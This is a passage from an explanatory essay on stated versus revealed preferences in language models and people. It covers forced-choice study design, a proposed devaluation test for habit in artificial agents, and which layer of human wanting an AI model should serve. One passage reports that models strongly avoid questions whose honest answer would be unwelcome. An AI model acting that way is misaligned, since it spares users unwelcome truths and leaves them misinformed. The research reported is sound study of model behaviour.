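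Part of the gap between statements and choices may come from how the questions are asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that most studies force a model to pick one of two options even if it has no preference. Someone who says she doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee isn't contradicting herself when she takes the tea. When the researchers let models give neutral answers when stating their preferences, and then excluded those answers, statements and forced choices agreed much better. When they also allowed neutral answers in the choices, models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

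Researchers also disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists a study by Gu and colleagues among those that found a large gap between statements and choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices in that study were hypothetical, since the models only said what they would do about a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues therefore made each of 20 models carry out the tasks it picked.

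In one experiment, a model could do a short or a long version of the same task, such as sorting 80 words or 160. Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. At that difference, the less attractive of two otherwise similar questions wins only about 14% of the time:

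$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{310/400}} \approx 0.14$$

Wang and colleagues note that developers often reward models for tedious work, so the dislike of tedium probably wasn't a goal of training. It might come from human writing, in which people complain about sorting lists. These choices are better evidence than hypothetical ones because the model has to do the task, but it is uncertain whether having to sort 160 words matters to a language model as much as it would to a person.

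### A devaluation test for an artificial agent

Even a long record of choices may not show what goal the choices serve. As part of a design for studying compulsive behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber propose giving an artificial agent a devaluation test like those researchers ran on rats.

Suppose an agent plays a game in which the left button produces coins and the right button produces keys. During training, coins and keys earn the same reward. One copy of the agent trains briefly and another for much longer. The researchers then make the coins worthless, either by telling both copies or by giving them coins in a separate phase where coins no longer earn a reward. Finally, each copy chooses between the buttons without feedback, so it can't learn from the test.

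The researchers also have to check that the agent knows which button produces which item, and that it turns down coins when someone offers them directly.

| What the agent does once coins are worthless | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stops pressing the left button | It was pressing for what the coins were worth |
| Keeps pressing, but only after long training, and knows what the button produces | Habit |
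| Keeps pressing after brief or long training, and doesn't know what the button produces | It never learned what its action was for |

If the researchers also ask the agent beforehand why it presses the button, the test can show whether its answer was right. "I press it to get coins I can use" implies that it will stop.

The two ways of making coins worthless test different things. A language model that reads "coins are now worthless" may stop because it is following that text, even if training gave it a strong tendency to collect coins. In the separate phase, the agent has to connect two experiences by itself, as the rats did with food and sickness. But that phase involves more training, which could change the agent in other ways, so a second copy should go through the same amount of training with an item unrelated to the buttons.

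Behaviour alone may still not settle the matter, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also switch off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent then stops pressing for worthless coins, it had been pressing out of habit despite knowing they were worthless. This test requires researchers to find that part of the network, which they may not be able to do in a large language model.

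The standard test also can't distinguish full planning from a shortcut that the review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes. An agent can store which situations usually follow each action without storing the steps in between. When coins lose their value, this agent stops pressing at once, just as a planner does. Changing the route instead of the reward can separate the two. Suppose the left button opens a red door that leads to coins, and the right button opens a blue door that leads to stones. The agent then starts a few times in front of the doors and finds that the red door now leads to stones and the blue door to coins. A planner will now press the right button to get coins, while an agent that stored only "left leads to coins" will still press the left one.

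Researchers have run devaluation tests on simulated learners. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent changed its behaviour right after devaluation if it had trained for 40 trials, but not if it had trained for 240. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports a similar pattern in an agent that learned to leave through one exit and then had to switch to another. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of practice switched quickly, and agents with more practice acted more from habit. But the designers built these agents to reproduce findings from animals, so the results show that their theories of habit work as intended rather than uncovering an unknown aim.

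Schulz and Scheuber haven't run their test on a language model. They cite evidence that GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task, which suggests that such models could pass at least the first part. The steering experiment by Yamin and colleagues was a partial substitute. They told the models which errors to treat as serious and then observed their choices. Those choices usually shifted in the right direction, but some models shifted too little or too far, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning shifted the wrong way in a quarter of cases. This shows how well a model adopts a goal from its instructions, but not what reinforcement learning had trained it to pursue.

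The evidence on habit is less clear in people than in animal experiments. In a study by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew had become worthless more often than healthy volunteers did. The patients also knew less about which response produced which outcome, so weak knowledge may have contributed as much as strong habit. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through long training, and failed each time. Anna's thirty years of Saturdays might have created a habit where their training did not, but nobody can test this with an experiment.

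### Which layer of human wanting should an AI serve?

Suppose Anna gets an AI assistant that plans her weekends. It will schedule her to be at the office if it goes by her choices, but it will probably book the train to her grandchildren if it goes by what she says.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks which kind of human valuing an AI should learn. He proposes judging each candidate by whether a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person living it. He then examines reward functions, which seem fundamental because people learn their other values from them, and those other values depend on circumstances. A life high in innate reward would have plenty of food, little injury or illness and, if social reward requires real relationships, good friends. It would also include some knowledge and achievement if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some psychologists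 and computer scientists think.

Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. If the reward is a signal inside the brain, an AI could give Anna a very rewarding life by stimulating the right neurons. If the reward is pleasure, a convincing simulation of a family could be as rewarding as a real one. And people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or nothing that fits the theory closely enough to count as a reward function.

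Butlin counts particular friendships among the things people have to learn to value, so Anna's reward function may include company but not her granddaughter. An assistant that served only Anna's innate rewards could replace the girl with any equally pleasant child.

A competing proposal is that human preferences are the values a critic has learned. These would include the granddaughter, and could include abstract things such as freedom if the brain's critic can assign value to ideas as well as to sights and sounds. The proposal could also be useful in engineering, because if a similar critic governed a machine's decisions, designers might be able to inspect or change the machine's aims there instead of searching the whole network.

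But Anna's critic may still assign a high value to the office because of what her salary once bought, and an assistant guided by that estimate would preserve the mistake. The proposal also leaves out what the actor has learned on its own, such as a settled habit of refusing a drug, which it would be strange for an assistant to ignore.

Choices and statements are easier for an assistant to observe. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared the two by having people convey their preferences to an AI that then decided for them. The AI served people better when it learned from their choices than when it followed their written instructions, partly because they found their preferences hard to put into words. Many people didn't recognise which method worked better for them. This is a good reason to learn someone's taste for risk from examples, but a weaker reason to book Anna into the office,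 because she may regret the choices that the assistant would learn from.

No single layer passes Butlin's test in every case, and an assistant doesn't have to rely on just one. It could tell Anna that she has missed eight of the last ten lunches and ask whether she wants to miss the next one. Her answer might still be a poor explanation of her past behavior, but she would give it knowing her record. If she wants to go, the assistant can block out Saturday and tell her daughter to expect her.
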